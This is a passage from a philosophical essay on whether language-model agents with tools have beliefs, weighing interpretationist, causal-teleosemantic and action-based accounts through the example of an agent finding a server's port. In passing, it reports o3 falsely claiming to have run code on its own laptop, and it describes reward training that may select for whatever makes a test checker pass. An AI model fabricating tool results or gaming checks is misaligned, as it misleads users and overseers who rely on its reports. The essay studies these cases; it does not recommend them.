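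*Davidson on Turing* (2005) rejects the argument as fallacious. It accepts that thinking about a particular person, Bob, depends partly on a causal connection to Bob, since otherwise nothing would make the thought about him rather than his exact double. But it doesn't follow that a machine with no such connections can't think at all, since it might still think about prime numbers, for example. This reply gives little support to the claim that a text-only model has beliefs about a particular server, because those beliefs would be like thoughts about Bob.

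### Shanahan's pot of water

Murray Shanahan makes a similar demand without relying on a theory of belief. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob and BOT, a simple question-answering program, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob could check a map, ask somebody who knows the region or argue the point with Alice, but BOT can do none of this. Shanahan doesn't mind people saying that BOT "knows" the answer, as they might say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but he doesn't think BOT has beliefs in the full sense.

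His condition applies to any belief about the world we share, not just beliefs about Burundi. He holds that a system can have such beliefs only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Without this ability, a system can't distinguish truth from falsehood, and there is no point in asking which beliefs it has.

A text-only model does change its answers when a user corrects it or gives it examples. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use this fact against a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. They argue that a model can change its mind within a conversation even though its weights stay fixed. This is a good answer to Helton, but it may not satisfy Shanahan, who wants evidence from the world, because all of the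 model's new evidence comes from what somebody chose to type.

Shanahan considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its model so that its predictions stay factually accurate. He admits that it is more compelling to describe this system as having beliefs, though only the whole system and not the language model inside it. He still hesitates because, he writes, more happens when Alice checks Wikipedia than an update to a model of which words follow which. She is a language-using animal who shares a world and an evolutionary heritage with other speakers, and our expectations about believers come from dealing with creatures like her.

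The hesitation doesn't follow from his condition, because a system could update properly on evidence and still be very unlike an animal. If only updating matters, there is a good case that the server agent meets the condition for ports, since it gives up 8080 after reading the file. If likeness to people also matters, tools help only a little.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) clarifies that his claim is about how people should use the word "belief", an approach he takes from the later Wittgenstein. He takes no position on what belief really is. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word isn't always appropriate for a model when it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing.

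Shanahan illustrates this with a pot of water. One person asks another whether the pot is full, and the other walks over, looks in and reports back. Shanahan takes the word "belief" to have its original use in scenes like this, where somebody finds something out and then speaks and acts differently. A simple chatbot can't do the same, because it can't go and look in the pot.

Shanahan thinks, however, that the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add capabilities. He starts with models that accept images, moves on to those that can retrieve web pages or run Python code, and ends with systems that control a robot or an avatar. This is more permissive than his 2022 paper, where he recommended being "just as cautious" about embodied systems as about disembodied ones. His example then was SayCan, a robot that could do far less than current agents. It had a small set of simple actions,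 and its language model suggested steps without information about what was in the room.

A user can now tell an agent to "go and look" at the server. The agent's switch from 8080 to 9090 has the same structure as the scene with the pot, but it can make this kind of switch only about things its tools reach. Shanahan's view therefore seems to support saying that the agent has beliefs about the server well before it supports saying that the agent has beliefs about pots.

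### The view that tools were never needed

Other philosophers think that Shanahan and Davidson ask for too much. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) borrow a distinction from William Child. Pure interpretationism is the view that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them. Supplemented interpretationism adds further conditions. Dennett, for example, requires the intentional stance to work better than treating the system as a physical object or an artefact. Davidson's triangle and the ability to update that Shanahan requires could be other conditions. Whether tools are necessary for belief depends largely on which conditions one accepts.

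Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models have had beliefs for some time. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated in 2023 with characters that ran on GPT-3.5. Each character had a written backstory and a memory file. The program recorded what happened near the character, then used the model to select relevant memories and plan the character's day. One character's backstory included a wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. That character invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

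On a standard account by Robert Stalnaker, a belief is a kind of disposition. Someone who believes it will rain tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it did rain and her other beliefs were true. The party planner seems to have such dispositions. It would also be hard to explain what its many conversations had in common without attributing to it the goal of holding a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like this have beliefs according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable theories that define belief by dispositions to act and reason.

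The example shows that an agent can meet these standards without contact with anything outside a simulation. But the character did interact with its surroundings, since its actions changed what it later observed. The example is therefore better evidence that belief doesn't need real-world tools than that it doesn't need interaction. By Dennett's reasoning about the thermostat, the character's beliefs would also be about residents of Smallville, not about people.

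The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever require even less. They say anyone can observe that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. They therefore credit chatbots with beliefs without first choosing a theory of belief, just as people credit one another with beliefs without studying neurons. On their view, an opponent who objects that a chatbot can't act on the world has to explain why that matters more than the evident fact that it answers questions.

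The argument depends on Cappelen and Dever's initial observation. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that people can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing. A chatbot is much more like a person than snow is. Still, Shanahan would grant that BOT produces correct answers but deny that it answers as Bob does, so Cappelen and Dever's observation already assumes most of what he disputes.

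Hofweber and colleagues propose a different requirement that also doesn't involve tools. Unlike imagining, a belief is defective if it is false. The standard for the states of a model trained only to predict text is how well they help to predict it. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth their standard, and they could then be beliefs even if the finished model can't look anything up. One difficulty is that human raters reward what they take to be true, so the standard may really be whether the raters agree with an answer.

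Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer more specific evidence in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and whose enemies had her arrested and executed when it ended. The facts fit Robespierre. This name for him is unlikely to appear in the training data, so the model probably didn't copy the link between the name and the person from there.

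Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt, so its meaning need not come from another person, such as the user who wrote the prompt. They think the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for him, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. They count behaviour as well explained by beliefs and intentions if that explanation is much simpler than the alternatives and makes accurate enough predictions across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. An apple's fall is not well explained this way, because gravity is just as simple an explanation and predicts more.

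Robespierre died in 1794, so tools can't put a model in contact with him, just as they can't put a historian who has read the same books in contact with him. If GPT-4 had beliefs about him, text was enough to produce them. The server is different because its port may have changed this morning. The interpretationist case for tools is therefore strongest for beliefs about the current state of particular things, and weak for beliefs about history or general facts.

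### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

Interpretationists have to attribute beliefs and desires together. If an agent connects to port 9090, it may believe that the server is there and want to reach it, or believe that the server is elsewhere and want to confirm that 9090 is unused. Interpretationists can choose between these explanations only by looking at many actions, and only if those actions serve a reasonably steady goal.

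Goldstein and Levinstein think sensitivity to prompts may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one end. They reply that each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. They also suggest that one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, could explain all the variation, and that the model might not always believe what it says.

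If a slightly reworded request creates a new agent with new beliefs, an interpreter can accommodate almost any inconsistency and predicts very little. Attributing a desire to please the user has a similar problem unless the interpreter can work out beforehand what would please her. Otherwise the desire is chosen to fit behaviour already observed, like the lectern's supposed desire to stay at the centre of the world.

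Longer runs help with part of the problem. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into steps, write and debug code across several files, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. If an agent trying to get a server working finds a way round ten different obstacles, that goal explains much more of its behaviour than it would in a single reply. The agent also has more chances to act on an earlier finding. If it discovers in the first minute that the port is 9090 and uses that port in a new script two hours later, it behaves as it would if it believed the port was 9090.

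A long run starts from a single prompt, so it can show that behaviour is steady after that prompt but not that it would have been steady after another. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the user sets the agent's goal, that its apparent goals may be a patchwork of training and instructions, and that each session starts without memory of earlier ones. The last point no longer holds for every agent, since some harnesses save notes and load them in later sessions.

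One could test this by giving an agent the same repair job in twenty different wordings and breaking the server in several ways. If the agent used different commands but kept trying to get the server running and kept track of its port, the variation would be evidence of belief, because a believer adapts its means to its circumstances. If an irrelevant change of wording changed which port the agent took to be the server's, that would be evidence against belief. The framing effects that Zhao and colleagues found suggest that some models would be affected by wording in this way.

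Steady behaviour could still reflect something weaker than belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should change with the evidence and stay the same across contexts. So an experimenter could keep the evidence about the port fixed and vary how much damage a mistake would do. A believer might check more carefully when the stakes are high, but shouldn't change its view of the port. Friedman and Duede also mention that a mind's beliefs may be fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. If that is true of people, some instability in agents is compatible with belief too.

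### Belief or role play

Another explanation is that the model is playing a part. Post-training and the harness's instructions set it up as a capable assistant, and it produces what such a character would write. The character believes that the port is 9090, much as Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer, but the model needn't believe anything. Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that people can use human terms for language models more freely if they describe the behaviour as role play.

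In ordinary conversation, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. To predict the character's next line, we have to work out what the character believes and wants, and we would make the same prediction if we credited the model with those beliefs. Dennett allows that two schemes of interpretation can be about equally good, with no further fact about which is right, and this may be such a case.

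Tools make it harder for an agent to play a role by following a script. An actor can play a chess grandmaster by moving the pieces as the script directs, but if he has to beat a strong opponent live on stage, he has to follow the actual game, whatever character he is playing. Similarly, an agent playing a server engineer has no script that gives the server's port. To keep up the role, it needs some state that depends on the port and guides what it does. Role play may explain why the agent acts like an engineer, but the agent still needs something that works like a belief about the server.

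Role play is a better explanation when a model invents tool results. For example, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, though it had none. A human programmer might well write that, so a system playing a programmer might write it too. A sincere false belief is a less natural explanation, because nothing had happened that could have misled the model.

An experiment could separate an agent's beliefs from those of the character it plays. The agent would play an engineer who is convinced that the server uses port 8080, but it would also have a file that lists the port as 9090 and a task that succeeds only if it connects to the right port. If the agent insisted on 8080 in conversation but connected to 9090, the best explanation would be that it believes the server uses 9090, even though its character doesn't. If it kept trying 8080 and failing, an interpreter could predict everything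 it did from the character's beliefs and would have no reason to attribute any other beliefs about the port to the agent.

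## Belief as a state with the right causal history

Two agents could pass every test an interpreter devises, even if one learned to repair servers by repairing them and the other learned only from text about repairing them. Interpretationists can ignore that difference. On causal accounts, whether an internal state is about a server, a file, or nothing depends on how the state is linked to outside things or how it arose.

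A state's content is what the state is about and how it represents that thing as being. A state can have content without being a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex, which represent edges in a scene but have no knowledge of edges. Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish content from belief, since nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations. So if tools give a model's states content, this rebuts the objection that nothing connects the model to the world, but it doesn't yet show that the model believes anything.

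### Information, dependence and function

The philosopher Fred Dretske set the weakest condition, in 1981. A state s carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions,

P(p | s) = 1.

Other philosophers require only that s make p more likely. On either version, the agent's first guess carries no information about the port of the user's server. Suppose 60% of servers like hers use port 8080. The agent guesses 8080 whatever her port is, so learning the guess leaves the chance that her server uses 8080 at 60%. Once the agent has read the configuration file, its state carries the information that the port is 9090, provided the file is up to date.

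That proviso makes false beliefs hard to explain, because no state can carry the information that the port is 9090 when the port is really 7070. Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of the period in which the system learned to use it. If the state occurs later when things are otherwise, it misrepresents them.

Jerry Fodor dealt with error differently. Zebras trigger the concept of a zebra, but mules painted to look like zebras occasionally do too. Fodor held that the concept is about zebras because the mules trigger it only because zebras do, and not the other way round. If zebras no longer triggered the concept, painted mules wouldn't either, since they trigger it only by looking like zebras, but zebras would still trigger it if painted mules didn't. He called this asymmetric dependence.

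Fodor's condition gives an awkward result for an agent with a single tool. When such an agent reads a configuration file and writes that the port is 9090, the server's port can trigger the state behind that statement only through the file. The file would trigger the same state even if the file had nothing to do with any server. The port's link to the state therefore depends on the file's link to it, which suggests that the state is about the file. Fodor faced a similar worry about the patterns of light that reach the eye. He answered that a cow can trigger thoughts of cows in indefinitely many ways, so its link to those thoughts doesn't depend on any particular one. An agent that can also list the open ports and try a connection is in a slightly better position, because no one file or message is essential. On Fodor's account, a second and third way of checking the port may do more than the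 first to make the state about the port.

Teleosemantics is stricter still, because it requires a history of selection as well as a link. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so only pumping is the heart's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander applied this idea to representation. Goldstein and Levinstein recount Neander's example of toads, which have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Toads with this state caught more flies, so evolution kept it. Its function is now to detect such things, and it malfunctions when it fires with nothing there. This explains how a state can be wrong without anyone having to interpret it. Most defenders of teleosemantics also accept learning as a kind of selection, so the view might apply to a neural network.

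### Whether text is link enough

Cats don't act directly on a text-only model, but they cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a long causal chain like this may satisfy even a simple causal theory. They add that a theory of content has to allow for indirect links anyway. In an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, a drop in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings on a storm. The needle represents the storm, though neither causes the other. Similarly, a maintenance schedule might cause a server to restart at midnight and cause a model that reads the schedule to predict the restart.

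Causal chains are easy to find, so they are weak evidence. The chain from cats to the model also includes typists and keyboards, so something else has to explain why the model's states are about cats and not keyboards. Nor can the chain explain a belief about the port, because nobody who wrote the training data knew which port this server would be using today.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who invented Izzy, start from words instead of internal states. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag 2025) discusses their example of Luke, who reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. Although the sentence is false and Luke knows nothing else about Peano, he has still said something about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may refer for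 the same reason. If so, a text-only model can refer to a user's server by picking up the phrase "my web server" from her. Its guess of 8080 is then a false claim about her machine.

Ostertag objects that a word's history doesn't determine what it refers to. Every sample of water that people have talked about contained H₂O, but it also contained oxygen, so the history of "water" can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. He also points out that Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If Kripke was right, inherited reference can't be the first step towards showing that models have minds, because it already requires an intention. Ostertag allows that models might have such intentions, or that Kripke's requirement might be wrong. GPT-4's use of an invented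 name for Robespierre is some evidence of an intention to refer, though this evidence comes from the model's behaviour and not from the word's history.

Even if a language model's words refer to things in the world, little follows about belief. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine an English speaker who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. Whether those sentences mean anything when she says them is a separate question from what she believes. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass from speaker to speaker but thinks this doesn't explain how a model uses it, for example to distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. For Rhee, that explanation has to come from the model's weights and activations, and a causal account of belief needs an explanation of the same kind, since beliefs are states of the believer.

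### Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions

*The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in its final form in February 2026. In it, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something outside language:

- Information: the state stands in appropriate causal-informational relations to that thing.
- Selection: the state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

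They think language models meet the information condition fairly easily, through the people who wrote the training text, much as most people rely on testimony to think about enriched uranium.

The selection condition is harder to meet, since next-token prediction seems to select only for tracking facts about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from any ultimate function it serves by doing so. Their clearest case is post-training for accuracy, in which judges pick the more truthful of two answers and training makes answers like it more likely. Internal states that carry information about uranium, for example, help the model answer questions about uranium accurately, so this training keeps and strengthens them. Success here depends on facts about uranium, rather than on which word came next in some document. The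 model needn't always succeed, just as a toad's detector can misfire and still have its function.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model has content. The abilities that impress people mostly come from the earlier stage of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are different things, since a simple animal can have states with content while a complex machine can produce impressive results without any. This reply fairly defends teleosemantics, but it won't persuade anyone who wants content to explain the abilities.

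They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations as if a disc had changed sides, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model therefore used the board state that the probe could extract. But the moves and the rules completely determine an Othello position, whereas nothing in a training set determines which port a stranger's server uses.

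Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither a body nor extra senses are necessary for content, because text and the right training can be enough. A body and extra senses are also not sufficient. CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions, receives images, but its training rewards only correct matches. In SayCan, a language model proposed a robot's next steps but never learned from whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to the robot did not change what its states were about. By contrast, developers trained RT-2 to turn images and instructions into successful movements, and this training may well have given its states new functions.

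### Two models and one server

The SayCan argument also applies to tools. If a developer connects a finished model to a search engine or a code interpreter, the model's input carries information it didn't carry before, but no process has selected any of the model's states for handling that information. Training the model on what happens when its code runs could provide that selection.

Two models could behave identically with the user's server but have different training histories. Developers trained the first on documents, including many about server repair, and then on human ratings of its answers. It first used a tool when somebody put it in a harness. The second began with the same training, but its developers also had it repair thousands of servers and rewarded it whenever a separate program could then connect to the server.

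Dretske's condition doesn't separate the tool-trained model from the text-trained one once each has read the file, because both models' states vary with the port in the same way. Fodor's probably doesn't either, since both models have the same ways of checking. Teleosemantics may separate them. In the tool-trained model, a state that carried the port number from the file to later commands survived because servers then worked. In the text-trained model, a similar state survived because it improved predictions or because raters preferred the resulting answers. The raters couldn't inspect a stranger's server, so at best they could see whether an answer agreed with the file.

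Now suppose the file is out of date and the port is really 7070. Both models report 9090. The tool-trained model's state has failed to do what training selected it for, so it misrepresents the port. The text-trained model's state has arguably done what training selected it for, which was to carry a value accurately from one part of a text to another. That model's report is still false as people understand the words, but the state itself may not have been about the port.

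Neither model trained on this particular server, so a critic might reply that neither has a state with the function of tracking its port. Millikan discussed a similar case, in which a chameleon sits on a background no chameleon has ever sat on. Its skin has the function of matching whatever is underneath, so its new pattern has the function of matching this background. The tool-trained model's states could get their function in the same way. But the argument may also work for the text-trained model. If accuracy training gave it a general function of producing true statements, then its state has the function of being right about this server too. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit such functions to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy, but there is no agreed way to decide how broadly to describe a subject. This server would probably be covered if the subject is "servers", but not if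 it is "facts that raters could look up".

In a stranger version of the comparison, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model that gets only ordinary text training but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights as one that also had post-training. They accept that its states would lack whatever content the other model got from post-training. A model whose random starting weights happened to match would have no content at all, although even a brief period of further training would begin to supply some. An interpretationist will find this hard to accept, because no future behaviour could reveal the difference. A defender can answer that the history explains why a state is there and what counts as an error in it, but once the weights are known, the history doesn't help predict what the agent will do next.

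Developers now often train models on whether their code passes tests, so for programming tasks many current agents resemble the tool-trained model more than the text-trained one. The test determines what this training selects for. If a model is rewarded whenever a start-up script prints "running", the states that survive training have the function of tracking the script's output, regardless of what the developers wanted. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if models have content, it may be partly or wholly "alien", because it follows what mattered for prediction or reward rather than the categories people use. A model could therefore have a well-grounded state that corresponds to no human word, perhaps one that tracks whatever makes this kind of checker return a pass.

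### Whether training on text selects for the wrong thing

Patrick Butlin raised the main difficulty in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), arguing that language models can't represent the concrete things people talk about because they perform only linguistic tasks. He thought chatbots were better candidates, because they may perform tasks that concern the world outside language. His argument against plain language models assumes that their task is only prediction, which Othello-GPT makes doubtful, at least for board games. His reason for excepting chatbots applies well to the tool-trained model, whose task was to get servers working.

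Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog whose detector fails to track flies goes hungry, so its mistakes have consequences in the same world it represents. A language model's training selects for suitable text. Raters do care about facts, but they judge accuracy by reading the model's text, and the model receives only a score. In Cojocariu's view, the model's connection to the world derives from that of the raters.

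He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. When the fly leaves, the frog's detector stops responding. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire now controls the model's states. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, and "heavy" applies to different things. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on what the settlers write.

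The example works well against a text-only model. But if the harness gave the model readings from a pressure sensor beyond the airlock, its states would vary with the Martian air much as the frog's vary with the fly. Training on execution results also partly answers the complaint about selection, because the score depends on how a program runs, not on a rater's opinion. Cojocariu would still object, because he thinks that reference grows out of an organism's experience of things that matter to it, and that attaching a camera to a system trained on huge batches of data wouldn't provide this. That is a further requirement, which the contrast between ancestry and coupling doesn't support, since a frog's detector would be just as closely coupled to flies if the frog felt nothing.

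Borrowed standards are also less unusual than he suggests. A trainee radiologist learns to recognise fractures largely from a teacher who tells her when she is wrong. The teacher's judgment determines which habits she keeps, but she still learns to detect fractures. If the teacher consistently mistook some harmless marking for a fracture, it would be less clear what she had learned to detect, and the same is true of a model whose raters share a mistake.

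### Selection within a single run

If a model's states can gain new functions only through training, they would gain none while the model is in use, since its weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, offers a way round this. Some experiments indicate that transformers learn in this way by carrying out something like a training procedure within their activations. If the examples concern something outside language, such as which colour a set of numbers stands for, the process might select activations for getting that right.

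Cojocariu dismisses the idea, arguing that such learning stays even more completely within text than ordinary training does. This objection applies to examples somebody typed, but less to an agent's own attempts. The harder problem is that changing in response to evidence isn't the same as selection. When the agent reads "port = 9090" and drops its guess, it has learned something, but no state has survived because it led to success.

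Trial and error looks more like selection. Suppose an agent needs an undocumented setting to make a server start. It tries six values, finds that the fourth works, and uses that value in every later command. The agent keeps using the value because it made the server start. The model's weights haven't changed, and the record of success is in the text that the harness keeps, so any resulting function may belong to the agent as a whole and not to the model. The function would last only as long as that text, but teleosemantic theories don't set a minimum lifespan for functions, and a rat can learn in one afternoon which lever gives food.

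### Learning from consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the most ambitious case for training on results in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that learning from human data can improve AI only up to a point, and that agents should learn mostly from their own interactions over long periods. In their view, rewards should depend on an action's consequences, not on an expert's judgment of it beforehand. A person's feedback can still count if it comes after the consequence, such as a report on how a cake tasted rather than a prediction from its recipe.

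Silver and Sutton discuss what agents will be able to do, not theories of content, but most of the objections to text-trained models wouldn't apply to an agent of the kind they describe. Its states would persist because they helped it bring about some result that didn't depend on how convincing a rater found its prose. If its weights also kept changing while it worked, selection would continue after developers released it, and the settlers' model would learn about Mars from its failures there.

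Systems that partly fit this description already exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from combinations of images, instructions, the robot's own position and records of its movements. They think that training selects some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. But movements demonstrated by people are still human data, so a robot trained to copy them has learned from the consequences of its own actions only where its own successes and failures affected the weights. People also choose the reward, but that doesn't remove the link to the world, just as a dog breeder's choices don't prevent a pointer from detecting birds.

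### From "file" to "cat"

Training with tools gives a model contact with a narrow range of things. An agent that has created, moved and deleted files thousands of times may have states whose function is to track files, but this work doesn't give it contact with cats.

Contact can spread between related words, though. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, a text-only model, on grids of zeros containing a single 1. After a few examples of 1s in the north or east of a grid, the model could correctly describe 1s in the south and west. It also coped with rotated grids, where it couldn't rely on the usual meanings of the directions. Similarly, after seeing shades of red paired with their numerical codes, it could match codes to blues. The model had apparently learned from text how the directions and colours relate to one another, so connecting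 a few of them to grid positions or codes helped it connect the others.

The examples were themselves text, and good answers don't prove that the model's states had acquired content. Still, the experiment suggests how far the effects of tool use might reach. Files belong to a closely connected system that includes folders, paths and permissions, and an agent that has learned to track some of these might need little further contact with the rest. Structure alone can't determine what the model's states represent because, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, several different sets of things can stand in the same relations. It can only extend a few connections that something else has fixed, and connections to files don't determine which states represent whiskers.

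Contact can also spread through definitions. In Harnad's example, somebody who already knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. An agent with good contact with files, clocks and error messages could learn "backup" or "timeout" this way, but it couldn't learn "cat" from those things alone. More general words might carry over to other subjects. Agents count and compare files, put them in order and find that some are missing, all of which can also be done with cats. So an agent might gain contact with the "three" in "three cats" but not with the cats.

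Researchers could measure how far contact spreads by training one copy of a model on real results of file operations and another on shuffled results, then comparing how the two represent "file", "folder", "drawer" and "cat". If the difference between the copies shrank steadily along that list, contact would seem to spread by similarity. If only the computing words differed, tool use would have connected just the model's computing vocabulary to the world.

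On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a model's states can be about cats even if the model has no tools, since training on accuracy ratings of its answers about cats may have been enough. But the model can't learn from such training where a particular cat is this evening. To find that out, it needs something like the log of a cat flap that reads the cat's microchip.

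## Belief as a guide to action

A cat-flap log can give an agent the information that the cat came in at six. On action-based accounts, the agent believes this only if the information guides what it does, for example by leading it to lock the flap for the night. On these accounts, a state's effects matter more than its origin.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early account of belief as a guide to action in 1927. He suggested that we can say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. On Stalnaker's account, someone who believes p tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the corresponding definition of desire, on which she desires p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make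 p true if her beliefs were true.

Since belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, one has to check whether all of someone's dispositions together fit a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Suppose an engineer believes that a server uses port 9090. She connects to 9090 if she wants to use the server, and blocks 9090 if she wants to cut it off. She also picks a different port for any new program.

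On this account, belief therefore requires actions, goals, and a state that links the two across many situations. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, borrows a description of such states from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On their description, a believer's information must be separable from its motivation, so that the same information can combine with different goals and with other information. The information must also have some internal structure, such as elements that stand for objects and properties, and it must change with new evidence.

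Coding agents seem to do well at using information to guide action. An agent that has read "port = 9090" can use the number to connect, to open a firewall or to avoid a clash, depending on the request, whereas a thermostat can use its reading only to switch the boiler. It is harder to show which state inside a model guides these actions. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent with other such states, readable by the same method across topics, and actually used to guide outputs. Millière and Buckner report that Herrmann and Levinstein think current methods of measurement fall short of this standard. Some probes that had learned to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

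### Whether a tool call is an action

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as a capacity to act on the world and on, or with, other agents. A tool call looks like an exercise of that capacity, but it is also just a string of tokens, and nothing happens if the harness ignores it. One could therefore say that the model only writes text and another program acts on it.

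A nerve signal to a muscle has no effect unless the muscle contracts, yet we still say the person raised her hand. The muscle doesn't interpret the signal or decide whether to obey it. But if a manager asks her assistant to raise the blinds, the assistant has to understand the request, could refuse, and raises the blinds for reasons of his own. Raising them is his action, even though he did it at her request.

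The important difference is whether an output's effect depends on somebody else's beliefs and choices. Most tool calls resemble nerve signals in this respect, because the harness runs any call that fits the agreed format. A call that waits for a person's approval is more like a request. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, Claudius, acted in both ways. The checkout applied its price changes automatically, but a person had to restock the fridge.

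A model that infers from a forecast that it will rain might tell you to take an umbrella, or it might signal a car's roof window to close. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, point out that this difference doesn't matter on the view that thinking is computation over representations. The inference is equally good either way. But if you take the umbrella, that action is yours and not the model's.

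Dung treats the difference as a matter of degree, which he calls efficacy. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information that a person acts on. It has low efficacy if it controls something while a person supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it succeeds in the physical world without help or monitoring. He accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy. But they clearly have beliefs about the room they are in, so belief can't require efficacy. Stalnaker's definition can allow for these beliefs, because asking a nurse to close the window is a way of acting on the belief that it's open.

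If asking counts as acting, a tool call can be an action even though it is a sentence, but only if the system had a purpose in producing it. Barandiaran and Almendros contrast reaching for a bicycle, which is an action, with being pushed towards it by the wind, which isn't. A marionette's movements may look purposeful, but the purposes are the puppeteer's. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude marionettes by denying mental states to anything whose every movement is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. A user who dictated each command would turn her agent into a marionette in this sense. But the user who wanted her server on port 8080 had no thoughts about the command that put it back on 9090, so her thoughts don't explain it.

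Experiments on animals suggest a way to test whether an agent makes a tool call to bring about its effect. Psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then let the rat press the lever without receiving any food. A rat that now presses less was pressing to get the food, whereas one that presses as much as before was acting from habit. Dung calls the first kind of control goal-directed and the second habitual.

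Suppose a coding agent always restarts a server after editing its configuration file. An experimenter could tell the agent that a restart today would interrupt an important payment. If the agent then postpones the restart, this is some evidence that it had been restarting the server because of what a restart does. The experiment would also have to use unfamiliar drawbacks, because the training text probably contains many warnings about interrupting payments.

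### Butlin on agency and desire

Even an agent that chooses a command for its effect might be pursuing only the user's goal. In *The Agency in Language Agents*, Patrick Butlin separates whether a system is an agent in a philosophical sense from whether it has desires. His test for agency is whether a system's sensitivity to instrumental value can explain its outputs. Reading a configuration file, for example, has instrumental value because it helps with a repair, though it repairs nothing by itself.

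A system is sensitive to this value if it changes itself in response to information about its goals, and so becomes more likely to produce outputs that further them over several steps. The Sorbonne Université slides explain that an image classifier does not qualify because it learns only to match inputs with outputs. A system also does not qualify if its designers worked out all its useful behaviour in advance, or if it improved once by luck.

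Butlin considers four kinds of system. A basic chatbot trained only to predict text is a borderline case, because it is unclear whether it learns systematically enough from its input. ChatGPT passes, though Butlin notes that its training rewarded replies to single prompts rather than whole conversations. The characters in Smallville pass because their memories and reflections help them choose useful actions. Reflexion passes most clearly, because it evaluates its own attempts and uses the evaluations in later ones.

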